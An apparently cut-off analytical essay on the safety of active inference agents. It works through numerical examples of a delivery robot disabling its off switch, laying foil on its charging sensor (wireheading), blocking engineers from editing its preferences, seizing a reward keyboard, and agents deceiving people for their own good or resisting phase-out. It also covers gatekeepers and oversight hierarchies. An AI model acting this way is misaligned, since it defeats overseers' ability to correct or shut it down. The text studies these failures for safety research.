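An auditor who has read the delivery robot's tables knows what the robot wants, but not yet whether it will behave safely. Among proponents, Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making", partly because an agent that minimises risk avoids bad outcomes. Millidge expects an agent that keeps track of its uncertainty to cope better with a badly specified goal. Wen argues that reward maximisers exploit flaws in their reward but active inference agents would not, and that the drive to minimise surprise makes an agent accept correction. Nobody appears to have tested these claims on a capable agent, but small calculations show what each one depends on.

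### Caution by the agent's own standards

Risk, the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes, grows when a plan gives a non-negligible probability to an outcome that the preferences make very improbable. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that an active inference agent avoids choices that can lead to a large loss, even if the average payoff is neutral. They consider this crucial for applications such as robot-assisted surgery. Their evidence is the maze with money in it, but the agent's caution there required preferences that weighted a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

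How cautious the agent is about one outcome depends on everything else in the preference table. Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot a preferred probability of 0.9 for arriving on time, just under 0.1 for arriving late, and 0.0001 for hitting someone. The robot can take a busy corridor, where it arrives on time 99 times in 100 and hits someone once, or a detour that always makes it late. The corridor has a risk of 0.14 nats and the detour 2.30, so the robot takes the corridor. It accepts a collision rate a hundred times higher than the seemingly cautious 0.0001 the engineer set, because always arriving late would depart even further from its preferences.

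The engineer would have to lower the preferred probability of a collision to about 10<sup>−98</sup> for that change alone to make the robot choose the detour. It is easier to weaken the preference for being on time. With preferred probabilities of 0.5 for on time and 0.4999 for late, the corridor scores 0.72 and the detour 0.69, so the robot takes the detour. Setting the preferred probability of a collision to exactly zero doesn't solve the problem, because every plan with any chance of a collision then gets an infinite score. In a busy building, that may include standing still.

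Some researchers instead use "caution" to mean a preference for outcomes that vary little. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes active inference as a form of risk-sensitive control when observations are random and count as rewards, because the agent favours actions that make them less variable. The agent has this preference when its model treats the variation as noise, but not when a hidden state explains it, as with the robot's two chargers.

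Adding ambiguity to risk does not make the agent more cautious either, because the total also equals the version of the formula that rewards information. An agent that avoids ambiguity will therefore also give up some of what it prefers in order to learn. It can even judge options it knows little about to be safe, as the agents in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* did with unfamiliar routes.

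### Doubt about the goal

Millidge argues that an agent certain of a slightly wrong goal may pursue it to an extreme nobody wanted. If the agent treated the goal as uncertain and estimated that uncertainty well, it would have a reason to hold back. Wen cites this as one of the main attractions of the Bayesian approach.

The best-known formal support is the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). According to the summary in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an AI agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to optimise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

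Suppose a robot estimates a 0.6 probability that people would welcome an action and a 0.4 probability that they would regret it. A welcome action is worth 1 and a regretted one −1. If the robot acts at once, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits for a person who is always right and who switches it off when the action would be regretted, its expected value is 0.6. The off switch is valuable to the robot because the person knows whether the action would be welcome.

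If the person is wrong one time in ten, waiting is still worth 0.5. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that people would welcome the action, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting only 0.85, so it acts. In this example, the robot waits only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting. An overconfident robot therefore stops deferring when people most need it to.

Active inference doesn't automatically make an agent uncertain about what people want. The delivery robot is unsure where the charger is, but its preference for charging stays fixed regardless. To get the benefit that Millidge describes, an engineer could model people's wishes as a hidden state that the robot infers from what they say and do. Expected free energy would then give the robot a reason to ask before acting, which is an advantage of using one formula for both goals and information. However, *Corrigibility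 Transformation* points out that the Off-Switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that getting an agent to do so is a difficult open problem.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, separates agents that are uncertain of their objective from agents that hold it as settled. Clark accepts that an uncertain agent does better to defer if its uncertainty is well calibrated and people choose rationally. For a settled agent, the possibility that people will intervene is a threat to its goal. A settled agent that cares about human welfare has no reason to kill anyone, but it may still have a reason to make sure that nobody ever uses their power to overrule it. An agent with a standard table C holds its objective as settled in this sense.

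Even real uncertainty gives the robot a reason only to consult people, not to leave them in control. In the example, a robot could disable the switch, ask the person's opinion, and then decide. It would follow the advice in the same cases as before and lose nothing by its own reckoning. The robot that was 95 per cent sure would still be 68 per cent sure after hearing "no", and would go ahead.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports another finding from the same work that is relevant to arguments for transparency. Giving people more information can make the agent less inclined to wait for them, because its decision to wait itself conveys information.

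### Tampering with the readings

In reinforcement learning, an agent might interfere with the program that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) imagines an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own, replacing its reward function with one that is always at its maximum. An active inference agent with a table C has no reward function to replace, and de Vries lists avoiding "a separate reward-design layer" among the advantages of the theory. (The game-playing agent AXIOM does take its reward from the game, so the point doesn't apply to the field's best-documented success.)

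An agent that prefers certain observations can get them by changing its sensors. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other ways of gaming a reward by whether the agent tampers with its observation channel. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

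Suppose the delivery robot can lay a strip of foil across its charging contacts, which makes the sensor report "charging" whether or not the battery is charging. Driving left gives the robot a 0.777 chance of a "charging" reading and has an expected free energy of 0.18 nats. The foil makes the reading certain and has an expected free energy of −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats, so the robot prefers the foil because its value is lower. The robot's curiosity offers some protection, since driving left would show it where the charger is and the foil would teach it nothing. However, the 0.18 already includes a 0.53-nat reduction for that information, which is not enough to change the robot's choice.

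*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses an early example of this problem, Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose a working box always gives a reward of 1, and an agent that ignores it averages 0.8. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 0.83, and the agent can become that confident by exploring.

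The paper's title suggests fixing this by defining the goal over the agent's model of the environment. In active inference, this means giving the robot preferences over hidden states. If the robot prefers that its battery *is* charging, and its model includes the effect of foil, it predicts "not charging" after laying the foil and gives that plan a score of 3.0, so it leaves the foil alone. Champion and colleagues favoured preferences over states for mathematical reasons, and the foil example adds a practical one.

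The protection depends on how good the model is. Suppose the model has no state for a bridged sensor, and a scrap of foil falls across the contacts. The robot sees "charging", infers that it is charging, and may learn that foil charges batteries. It would then lay foil across the contacts itself, because its model predicts that this will charge the battery. An auditor reading its table B might notice the strange entry if the table was small and the states had names.

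Improving an agent's model may not remove its uncertainty, because two different models can fit the same experience. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. The reward could be whatever someone types, or it could be how satisfied the operators are. A purely Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard once to find out which model is right. The paper's proposed agent leaves the keyboard alone, because it judges each plan by how it would turn out under the worst-case model among those it takes seriously. An active inference agent with a bonus for information has, if anything, an additional reason to try the experiment. Such an agent therefore needs to act with restraint when it is uncertain, as well as represent its uncertainty.

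The robot might also edit table C itself. If it judged future outcomes by whatever table it would then hold, it could give itself a preference for a flat battery and sit still. Judging them by its present table removes that incentive but gives the robot a reason to stop other people from changing its preferences. Suppose an engineer wants to put the robot into storage and plans to change its preference to "not charging". By the present table, where lower scores are better, the result of that edit scores 3.0, while blocking the edit may score as little as 0.05.

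### Information, control and staying switched on

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes instrumental convergence as the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of others. Examples are preserving one's goals, staying in existence, acquiring resources and information, and keeping one's options open. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes AI agents' resistance to deactivation in adversarial tests to their goals, tools and awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct.

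Leventov, who is sympathetic to active inference, reads it as a formal account of instrumental convergence, and equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. Over an indefinite future, an agent can keep improving its score by planning further ahead and getting better at carrying out its plans. Both require computing power, energy, data and continued operation. Leventov also finds it far from obvious that such agents are corrigible, even in principle.

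Equating the two is too strong, because an agent that looks one step ahead and prefers to sit still can minimise expected free energy without acquiring anything. But the reasoning is sound for agents with long horizons. Information is useful for achieving most goals, and expected free energy also rewards it directly. A robot has to stay switched on to keep learning, and better sensors, more memory and access to locked rooms all increase what it can learn.

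Researchers measure an agent's control over its surroundings by empowerment, the most information, in bits, that its choice of action can carry about its next observations. A robot has two bits of empowerment at a junction where four moves reliably lead to four different views, and none in a cupboard where every move leads to the same view. It also has none when it is switched off. The standard formula for expected free energy contains no empowerment term, so an active inference agent seeks control only when control helps it reach preferred outcomes or learn something.

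Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, adds empowerment to curiosity and defines agency as a balance between them. Kapelko finds that these two drives cover every instrumental goal on a list. Resource acquisition and freedom from interference fall under empowerment, and self-preservation falls under both. Kapelko calls this empirical evidence, but it is an informal table, not the result of an experiment, and terms as broad as curiosity and empowerment would fit almost any list.

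Wen argues that active inference promotes corrigibility, but also expects it to produce instrumental convergence. In Wen's proposed system of language-model agents, individual agents may hoard useful observations, form coalitions to share knowledge, and build reputations that help them bargain for resources. Wen asks future researchers to monitor the "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out". As a safeguard, Wen proposes requiring agents to state these instrumental goals in ordinary language as extensions of their main preferences. This would help if the stated goals determined what the agents did, but nobody has shown that they do.

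An agent may not pursue a goal even if the goal would be useful to it, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises writers who infer that it will. People, for example, often refuse to set aside their scruples even for a large gain. The delivery robot never hoards batteries, because no policy on its list includes hoarding them. But only its preferences and its list of policies restrain an active inference agent. If a longer list includes a plan to disable the off switch, and that plan has the lowest score, the agent will choose it.

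### A switch-off calculation

We can calculate whether disabling the switch has the lowest score. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robot has one task, which can end with "task done" or "switched off". The engineer gives "task done" a preferred probability of p and "switched off" the remaining 1 − p. If the robot leaves the switch alone, people use it half the time. If it disables the switch, it will certainly finish the task. The robot will observe which outcome occurs, and its model has a state for each, so ambiguity is zero and only risk affects the score.

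| | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.105 | Disable |
| p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | Leave |

The scores are equal at p = 0.8, and below that the robot leaves the switch alone. An agent that maximises expected log preference disables the switch whenever p exceeds 0.5, because its score is highest when the more preferred outcome is certain. So when p is between 0.5 and 0.8, the active inference robot accepts the possibility of shutdown, unlike the maximiser.

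This is an advantage, and it explains why part of Clark's argument doesn't apply to the robot. Clark assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and for such an agent a mixture of two outcomes is never better than getting the better one for certain. The active inference robot violates that assumption. With p at 0.7, its ideal is for people to switch it off 30 per cent of the time. It tolerates this because its preferred distribution includes shutdown. It doesn't believe people are right to switch it off, and it learns nothing about its goal when they do.

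The threshold depends on how often people use the switch. If they use it with probability q, and H(q) is the entropy of whether they do, the robot is indifferent when

ln[p / (1 − p)] = H(q) / q.

| How often people use the switch | The robot disables it if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.996 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.963 |
| Half the time | 0.80 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.59 |

The robot tolerates an off switch that people hardly ever use, but its tolerance nearly disappears if it works so badly that they want to stop it nine times in ten. For safety, it should become more tolerant of the switch as people want to use it more often.

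Several ordinary design choices reduce the advantage further:

- **Noise.** If the robot's model has no state that explains the shutdowns and treats them as random readings, ambiguity adds 0.693 nats to the score for leaving the switch alone. The threshold then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the same as for the maximiser.
- **Curiosity.** At p = 0.5, suppose that finishing the task would also teach the robot something. Leaving the switch alone secures only half of that information on average. If the information is worth more than two bits, the robot disables the switch.
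- **A longer horizon.** Suppose the robot plans ten tasks ahead, faces an even chance of shutdown before each one, and stays off once people have switched it off. The threshold falls to 0.56.
- **Random choice.** A robot that draws its plans from a softmax disables the switch 60 per cent of the time at p = 0.9, and still does so a third of the time at p = 0.5.

An engineer could lower p for safety, but this can produce the opposite failure. If p is 0.5 and people use the switch only one time in ten, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.37 nats by not interfering. It would incur none by behaving badly enough to get switched off half the time. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, discuss this danger for AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had objected in 2015 that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson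 argue that designers can overcome the problem, and that the goal has advantages, such as revealing dangerous capabilities when the AI uses them to reach the switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, since encouraging people to stop it may be desirable when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The paper is not defending misbehaviour aimed at reaching a target frequency of shutdowns.

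### Surprise and correction

Wen's claim that minimising surprise promotes corrigibility is intuitively appealing, but nothing in the formula favours learning from corrections over avoiding them. A correction is an observation the agent did not expect. The agent can reduce such surprises by changing its model so that it needs correcting less often, or by avoiding the person who makes the corrections. Disabling the switch, as in the example, also makes the agent's future very unsurprising.

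An agent can also learn from a correction exactly as the theory prescribes and still disregard it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a foot in its path. Its model puts the chance of hearing someone shout "stop" at 90 per cent if there is a foot and 5 per cent if there isn't, since people in the building shout at each other. After a shout, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a foot to about 15 per cent. The robot has minimised its free energy and believes that the person shouting is probably not warning it about anything. Whether it stops depends on how strongly it prefers not to hit feet.

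Wen proposes including "immutable safety constraints" among the system's initial preferences. This could prevent some accidents, but it is in tension with corrigibility, which requires that people can also correct mistakes in the constraints. Wen also suggests two sensible tests, which measure how agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task and how far their preferences drift from the original ones. Wen has not run these tests and describes the predictions as hypothetical.

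Nayebi offers a more direct way to build in acceptance of correction, based on five requirements: an agent should shut down when people ask, not stop them from asking, not bring about its own shutdown, pass these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five across all environments where it can turn itself off or rewire its reward and where some catastrophes earn it positive reward. The theorem covers a reward maximiser that uses log preferences as its reward, but doesn't directly cover expected free energy, which depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens. The same conflict still arises whenever a better task result can make up for a disabled switch in a single total.

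Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. An engineer could add similar priorities to an active inference agent. In the example with p = 0.9, a penalty of more than 0.41 nats for disabling the switch would protect it. If the robot plans ten tasks ahead, the penalty has to exceed 17.6 nats. Nayebi can guarantee that deference always outweighs the task because the reward for the task has an upper limit. The engineer would have to cap risk, which otherwise grows without limit as a preferred probability approaches zero. With these additions, the agent's willingness to be switched off would come from the priorities and not from minimising surprise.

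### Forecasting an agent in a new setting

If people can't count on an active inference agent to be cautious or corrigible, they will want to know beforehand what it will do. The obvious method is to watch how it behaves, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this can establish little, even under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the agent always chooses the best action according to its own causal model, that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where people observed the agent, and that the observers know what the agent is trying to maximise.

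Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure level. The AI then moves to patients who take another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on every observation from training but make different predictions for the new patients. One predicts that A works for 20 per cent of them and B for 80 per cent, so an AI with this model chooses B. The other predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, so an AI with that model chooses A. No amount of data from the original setting can distinguish the two models, because nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent of patients respond at the new blood pressure.

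Observers can sometimes rule out a decision. In the example, Bellot and colleagues' formula implies that they can do so only if more than half of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, and even then they may not be able to. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range. But if the agent learns that some part of its world has changed, and observers know which part but not how it changed, they cannot rule out any decision. The bounds also widen if the agent has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one.

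Bellot and colleagues say the uncertainty arises because observers do not know the mechanisms inside the AI, and suggest that their results support work on designing and inferring world models. This helps the case for active inference. If the medical AI kept its model in labelled tables, an inspector could set the blood pressure to the new level, rerun the calculation, and see which treatment the AI would choose. In the switch-off example, an inspector who knew p, q, the planning horizon and the treatment of noise could predict, before the robot was built, that it would disable its switch. Someone who had only watched the robot in a laboratory where the switch was out of reach could not make that prediction.

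The forecast holds only while the numbers used to make it stay the same. Suppose the robot has p = 0.9 and believes that people use the switch one time in ten (q = 0.1). An inspector calculates that it will leave the switch alone, and approves it. Over the next month people keep stopping the robot, and its estimate of q rises. Once the estimate passes about 26 per cent, disabling the switch has the lower score. The inspector could have calculated this threshold in advance, but not whether the robot would reach it, because that depends on what people do.

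Kapelko goes further and claims that predicting an agent takes its entire database of past experience, because knowing the formula it optimises is not enough. An agent that runs as software can be predicted with less, because its current program and memory fix the probabilities of its next action, however it acquired them. An engineer can copy both and run the copy in a simulated corridor. The copy starts to go out of date when the agent makes its next observation, and the simulation may leave out what the agent meets next, but neither problem makes the agent's full history necessary.

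Nayebi proves that, even with full access, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program will eventually stop, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. This result concerns arbitrary agents and an unlimited future. For a fixed number of steps, Nayebi shows that auditors can certify safety in reasonable computing time, so an inspector could aim to certify the delivery robot for its next shift and check it again before the following one.

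## Who sets the preferences, and how oversight would work

An inspector who certifies the delivery robot for its next shift has to take its preferences as given. A designer may have written them, the robot may have learned them from experience or from people, or a higher-level agent may have passed them down. What an overseer can see and change depends on where the preferences came from.

| Source of the preferences | What an overseer can inspect | What an overseer can change |
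|---|---|---|
| A designer | The numbers in table C | The numbers, with effect from the next plan |
| The agent's experience | The numbers and the counts behind them | The counts, the learning rate, or what the agent experiences |
| People's behaviour | The numbers and the demonstrations behind them | The choice of demonstrators, or the learned numbers |
| A higher-level agent | The instruction at each level | The top instruction, though its effect depends on every level below |

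Designers have the most direct control over an agent's preferences but little guidance on how to set them. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* says that researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how to specify preferences. When researchers test agents in environments built for reinforcement learning, they commonly treat the environment's reward as the preferred observation, so whoever designed the reward has in effect chosen the agent's goal.

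If an agent learns its preferences from experience, nobody has to choose the numbers, but the agent may come to want the wrong thing, like the robot that learned to prefer a flat battery. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) let agents learn by the same kind of counting, starting from one count for every outcome. Some agents could learn to seek the Frisbee and others to seek holes, depending on what they met. If an agent falls into a hole three times before it finds the Frisbee, its counts are 4 for holes and 1 for the Frisbee, so it gives holes a preferred probability of 0.8. It then heads for holes, and each fall adds to the count for holes.

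*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) uses the same kind of rule, with a learning rate that sets how much each observation adds to the counts. An overseer can read and reset the counts, but the agent will resume counting unless the overseer also switches off learning. Correcting the agent by example is slower, because an agent that has seen a thousand holes must see about a thousand Frisbees to become indifferent between the two.

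*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes learning preferences from expert demonstrations and links this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot learns from porters who always take the left corridor because a door on the right used to stick. It may learn to prefer the left corridor for its own sake, and keep using it after someone repairs the door. Table C would show the preference but not the reason, so an overseer would have to go back to the demonstrations or ask the porters.

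### Empowerment and the case for shaping preferences

Wilson and colleagues argue that the controls that work on an agent depend on how much agency it has. They measure agency by empowerment, the agent's control over what it observes next. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A; O),

where I is the information that the action A carries about the next observation O. The maximum is over every possible way of mixing the actions, so the measure ignores what the agent would want to do. They calculated it for the maze with cheese, a shock and a cue, using beliefs that they set by hand.

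| Moment | What the agent expects from its three actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right each bring cheese or shock at even odds; the cue brings an arrow | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| In an arm | Every action brings the same observation again | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| After the cue | One arm brings cheese, the other brings a shock, and the cue brings an arrow | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

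At the start, the agent has three actions but only two distinguishable results. Reading the arrow separates left from right, so gaining information also gives the agent more control. Wilson and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to add empowerment as a separate goal, because an agent that explores to lower its free energy will gain it anyway.

They then conclude that control has to move from outside an agent to inside it as the agent's empowerment grows. In their account, agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, and agents with intermediate empowerment respond to direct controls and preference shaping. Agents with high empowerment require "internalist governance", meaning social, normative or other input that engages the agent's own model.

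The maze simulation gives little support for this. It contains no overseer, no constraint and no attempt to change the agent's preferences. The three levels of agency also belong to one agent at different moments. Reading an arrow gives it high agency, and one step later, when it reaches the cheese, it has none. Matching oversight to its level of agency would mean switching from physical barriers to moral persuasion and back within two moves, which would not be a sensible way to oversee it.

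An external constraint would work on the high-agency agent, but it would do so by reducing the agent's empowerment. Suppose an overseer locks the arm that contains the shock, so that trying to enter it leaves the agent looking at the arrow. Two of the agent's three actions now have the same result, and its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1.

The measure also depends on how the designer codes the observations. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that in the pymdp library's version of the maze, the agent can tell the left arm from the right by position alone, so its empowerment is at its maximum from the start and the cue adds nothing. If one counts only the reward channel, which the agent has preferences over, the values are again 1, 0 and 1.585, but someone has to decide which channel matters. They also note that an agent that loves cheese has zero empowerment throughout if one counts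 only the actions it would actually choose.

Their conclusion can be better supported without the maze, because a capable agent may find ways around locks, which makes its preferences matter more. But an agent that judges the future by its present preferences also has a reason to stop people from changing them, as the robot bound for storage did. Greater capability can therefore weaken both locks and people's control over the agent's preferences, so an overseer would be unwise to give up one for the other. Wilson and colleagues declare no competing interests, although two of them, Albarracin and Friston, have listed affiliations with the VERSES research lab on other papers.

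### A gatekeeper with its own preferences

External control can also use preferences. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gatekeeper, a separate program that simulates what an agent is about to do, scores the results against preferences supplied by stakeholders, and intervenes if the score is too high. The agent cannot see these preferences, which is meant to make them harder to game. The agent does not have to be readable, as long as the gatekeeper can simulate it.

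Stakeholders assign a loss L to each outcome, and the preferred probability of an outcome is proportional to e<sup>−βL</sup>. To set β, they say how many times more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. If the answer is 100 and the losses run from 0 to 10, then β = ln(100)/10 ≈ 0.46.

Walters and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated motorway with 24 vehicles. Twelve were background traffic, and the other twelve could drive in an aggressive "Hotshot" style or a "Defensive" one. Gatekeepers controlled the style of four or all twelve of these. Every five steps, each gatekeeper ran 128 simulations of the next ten steps and scored them for speed, collisions and driving too close. It then averaged its score with those of its neighbours. A score above 2.2 switched the car to Defensive, and a score below 1.8 switched it back. The team ran each set-up 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps.

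With four gatekeepers, collisions were slightly but measurably rarer than in an all-Hotshot fleet. With twelve, the fleet matched the all-Defensive fleet on collisions for the first half of the run, then diverged from it. Around step 25, its average loss was well below that of both the all-Hotshot and all-Defensive fleets, because the cars could drive fast when the road allowed it. Typically, 10 to 40 per cent of the twelve cars were driving defensively at any time. Some collisions still occurred, both with gatekeepers and in the all-Defensive fleet.

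This is reasonable evidence for looking ahead and intervening, but not for using free energy. The general formula includes a term that can either reward or penalise information. Walters and colleagues suggest penalising it in safety-critical uses, because rewarding it would make a manoeuvre look safer merely for being informative. They dropped the term in the experiment because the simulation was fully observable, which left ordinary discounted expected utility as the score. The experiment also did not test whether hiding the preferences helps, because the cars followed fixed rules and could not have gamed anything.

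Averaging scores between neighbours can hide a dangerous car, an effect the results do not show separately. Suppose one car's score is 4 and its three neighbours each score 1. The average is 1.75, so the dangerous car may stay in Hotshot, and would even return to it from Defensive. The overseers can correct this by changing the gatekeeper's rules without changing the driving software, which is the main attraction of the design. Kaufmann works for the company Primordia, and some of the team are affiliated with the Gaia Protocol, which the paper discusses as a related proposal for coordinating models.

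### Agents that infer what people want

The gatekeeper's stakeholders still have to write down a loss. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent infer people's preferences itself. It would learn a model of each person's world model, much as computational psychiatrists look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. It would then act to fulfil the preferences it inferred.

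Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's own model, ln P(d), where d is the data the person has received, and harm as its negative. If P is a forecast, this definition gives the wrong answer. Suppose a patient hopes for a clear scan but gives bad news a probability of 0.9. Her well-being is then −0.11 after bad news and −2.30 after good news, so an agent trying to help her would favour bad news. Da Costa and colleagues can reply that in active inference a person's model describes how things *should* go, so it contains her hopes. But the agent would have to separate her hopes from her forecasts by observing only what she does.

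They sketch Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an illustration. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a person or allow a person to come to harm. The agent gets a preferred distribution over a person's harm in which low harm is much more probable than high harm, and it tries to reduce its uncertainty about that harm. Only this law is built in. The agent learns the other two, obeying orders and protecting its own existence, because disobedience tends to harm people and a broken robot cannot help anyone.

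An agent that learns obedience in this way obeys only while doing so seems to serve people's well-being. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that such agents would do what they judged best for people even against those people's explicit orders, and that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. They also say that empathy alone does not make an agent safe, since manipulators also benefit from understanding people. They suggest limiting what these agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. That would again be an external constraint, and people would have to judge when to lift it.

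None of this exists yet, because it requires agents that can learn the structure of someone else's model, a capability that Da Costa and colleagues say "remains to be developed". The paper declares no competing interests, though Da Costa lists the VERSES research lab as his affiliation.

### Ecosystems, standards and hierarchies

Most organisations would run more than one robot. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) expect advanced AI to emerge from a network of people and machines rather than from a single powerful system. They compare this network to six friends in a dark room with an elephant. Each friend feels a different part, and they quickly agree that it is an elephant because they share the concepts "trunk", "leg" and "tail". Artificial agents would likewise share parts of their generative models and send each other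 beliefs as probabilities.

Shared beliefs can make a group more accurate. If two delivery robots independently see a flash on the left, the odds that the charger is there are 4.5 × 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.953 instead of the 0.818 from one sighting. But suppose the second robot saw nothing and merely repeats what it heard from the first. If the first robot treats this as new evidence, it also reaches 0.953, from only one sighting. Friston and colleagues want every message labelled with its source and the part of the model it concerns. An overseer would need those labels to tell whether the robots agree because each has its own evidence or because one is repeating the other.

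Their ethical discussion is more cautious than the rest of the paper. They warn against losing diverse perspectives and raise the question of "authority and power". They say that technical means alone cannot resolve the danger of biased systems in unequal societies, and they expect that regulation and social norms will also be needed. They also mention research in which agents that prefer certain partners form echo chambers.

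The January 2024 version of the ecosystems paper set a timetable of two years for agents that can take their users' perspective and eight years for a shared superintelligence. The two years have passed, and no published system can do this in any general way. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023) is also enthusiastic but describes the necessary technology as "very demanding and currently not yet available". The ecosystems paper's 20 authors all list an affiliation with VERSES, which had a commercial interest in the vision.

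One part of the plan became an official standard on 28 May 2025, when the IEEE (2025) approved standard 2874-2025 for the "Spatial Web", which it lists as active. The standard describes a common way for robots, sensors and software to identify objects and places, credentials that control who may read or change data, and contracts that both people and machines can read. A hospital could use such credentials to keep a delivery robot out of a ward at night, whatever the robot's preferences. This is useful for oversight, but it is again an external control. The IEEE's description does not mention active inference or any check on an agent's preferences.

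The standard's content is identical to a document that the Spatial Web Foundation supplied. Gabriel René, who chairs the working group, is also an author of the ecosystems paper. VERSES describes itself as "instrumental" in defining the standard and getting it through approval. The working group lists no active projects. VERSES is discontinuing its AI operations, so it is unclear who will promote the standard's use with active inference agents.

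Wen, of IBM, proposes keeping human values at the top of the hierarchy of language-model agents. Each level passes preferences to the one below, along with how confident it is in them. The higher the confidence, the closer a preference is to an order and the less room it leaves for judgement. Several agents can check an important decision, and Wen argues that an error at one level cannot spread without approval from above.

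People at the top might still not learn what is happening at the bottom. Wen's agents prioritise observations that surprise them when deciding what to report upwards. If a robot has learned to expect to brush against people in a narrow corridor, the contact no longer surprises it and may never be reported to a person. An approval rule also does not contain physical mistakes, such as a robot running over someone's foot, because the agents at the bottom act directly, without waiting for permission.

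Preferences may also change as they pass from one level to the next. A hospital might ask for deliveries that are "prompt and considerate", a scheduling agent might turn this into "within four minutes", and the robot might receive only the time limit. An overseer with time to read all three instructions would notice the loss. Wen allows agents to learn some preferences from their environment rather than receive them from above. Wen also suggests encrypting beliefs to protect them from attackers, so overseers would depend on whoever held the keys.

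### When people disagree

"Human values" at the top of a hierarchy, or "stakeholders" behind a gatekeeper, can refer to people who disagree, even though each term can sound like one person with one set of preferences. Suppose a building manager wants the delivery robot to drive fast and gives "fast" a preferred probability of 0.95, while the night cleaners, who share the corridor with it, would give "fast" 0.2. Averaging the two gives 0.575, while multiplying them and rescaling, the usual way to combine independent evidence, gives 0.83. Both methods treat the two sides equally, yet the second produces a robot that mostly does what the manager wants. A robot that tries to match the average would drive fast on a little over half its trips, which might satisfy neither side.

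Even if the agent infers each person's well-being, someone still has to choose its preferences. For several people, Da Costa and colleagues suggest one possible preference distribution that treats everyone's harm equally and independently. If the preferred probability of harm h falls as e<sup>−h</sup>, the penalty is the total harm, so ten units of harm to one cleaner count the same as one unit to each of ten cleaners. If it falls as e<sup>−h²</sup>, the penalty is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the agent strongly avoids concentrating harm on one person. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of distribution a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open.

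Transparency helps only partly. The cleaners could see from the table that the manager's wishes had counted for more, which they could not learn from an opaque network. But they would need access to the table, someone to explain it, and a way to get it changed. In most workplaces the manager would have all three and the cleaners none, and the mathematics of active inference does not change that. An organisation that wanted to be fair would have to decide who may edit table C, record whose wishes each number represents, and give the people in the corridor a way to object.

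### Categories that the preferences do not mention

Even if everyone agrees on table C, an agent that learns may discover categories the table doesn't cover. Suppose the table assigns a probability of 0.9 to a clean trip, 0.0999 to bumping into furniture and 0.0001 to hitting a person. The robot has been classing wheelchairs as furniture, and now learns that they are a separate category. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the software needs a rule for fitting in the new category.

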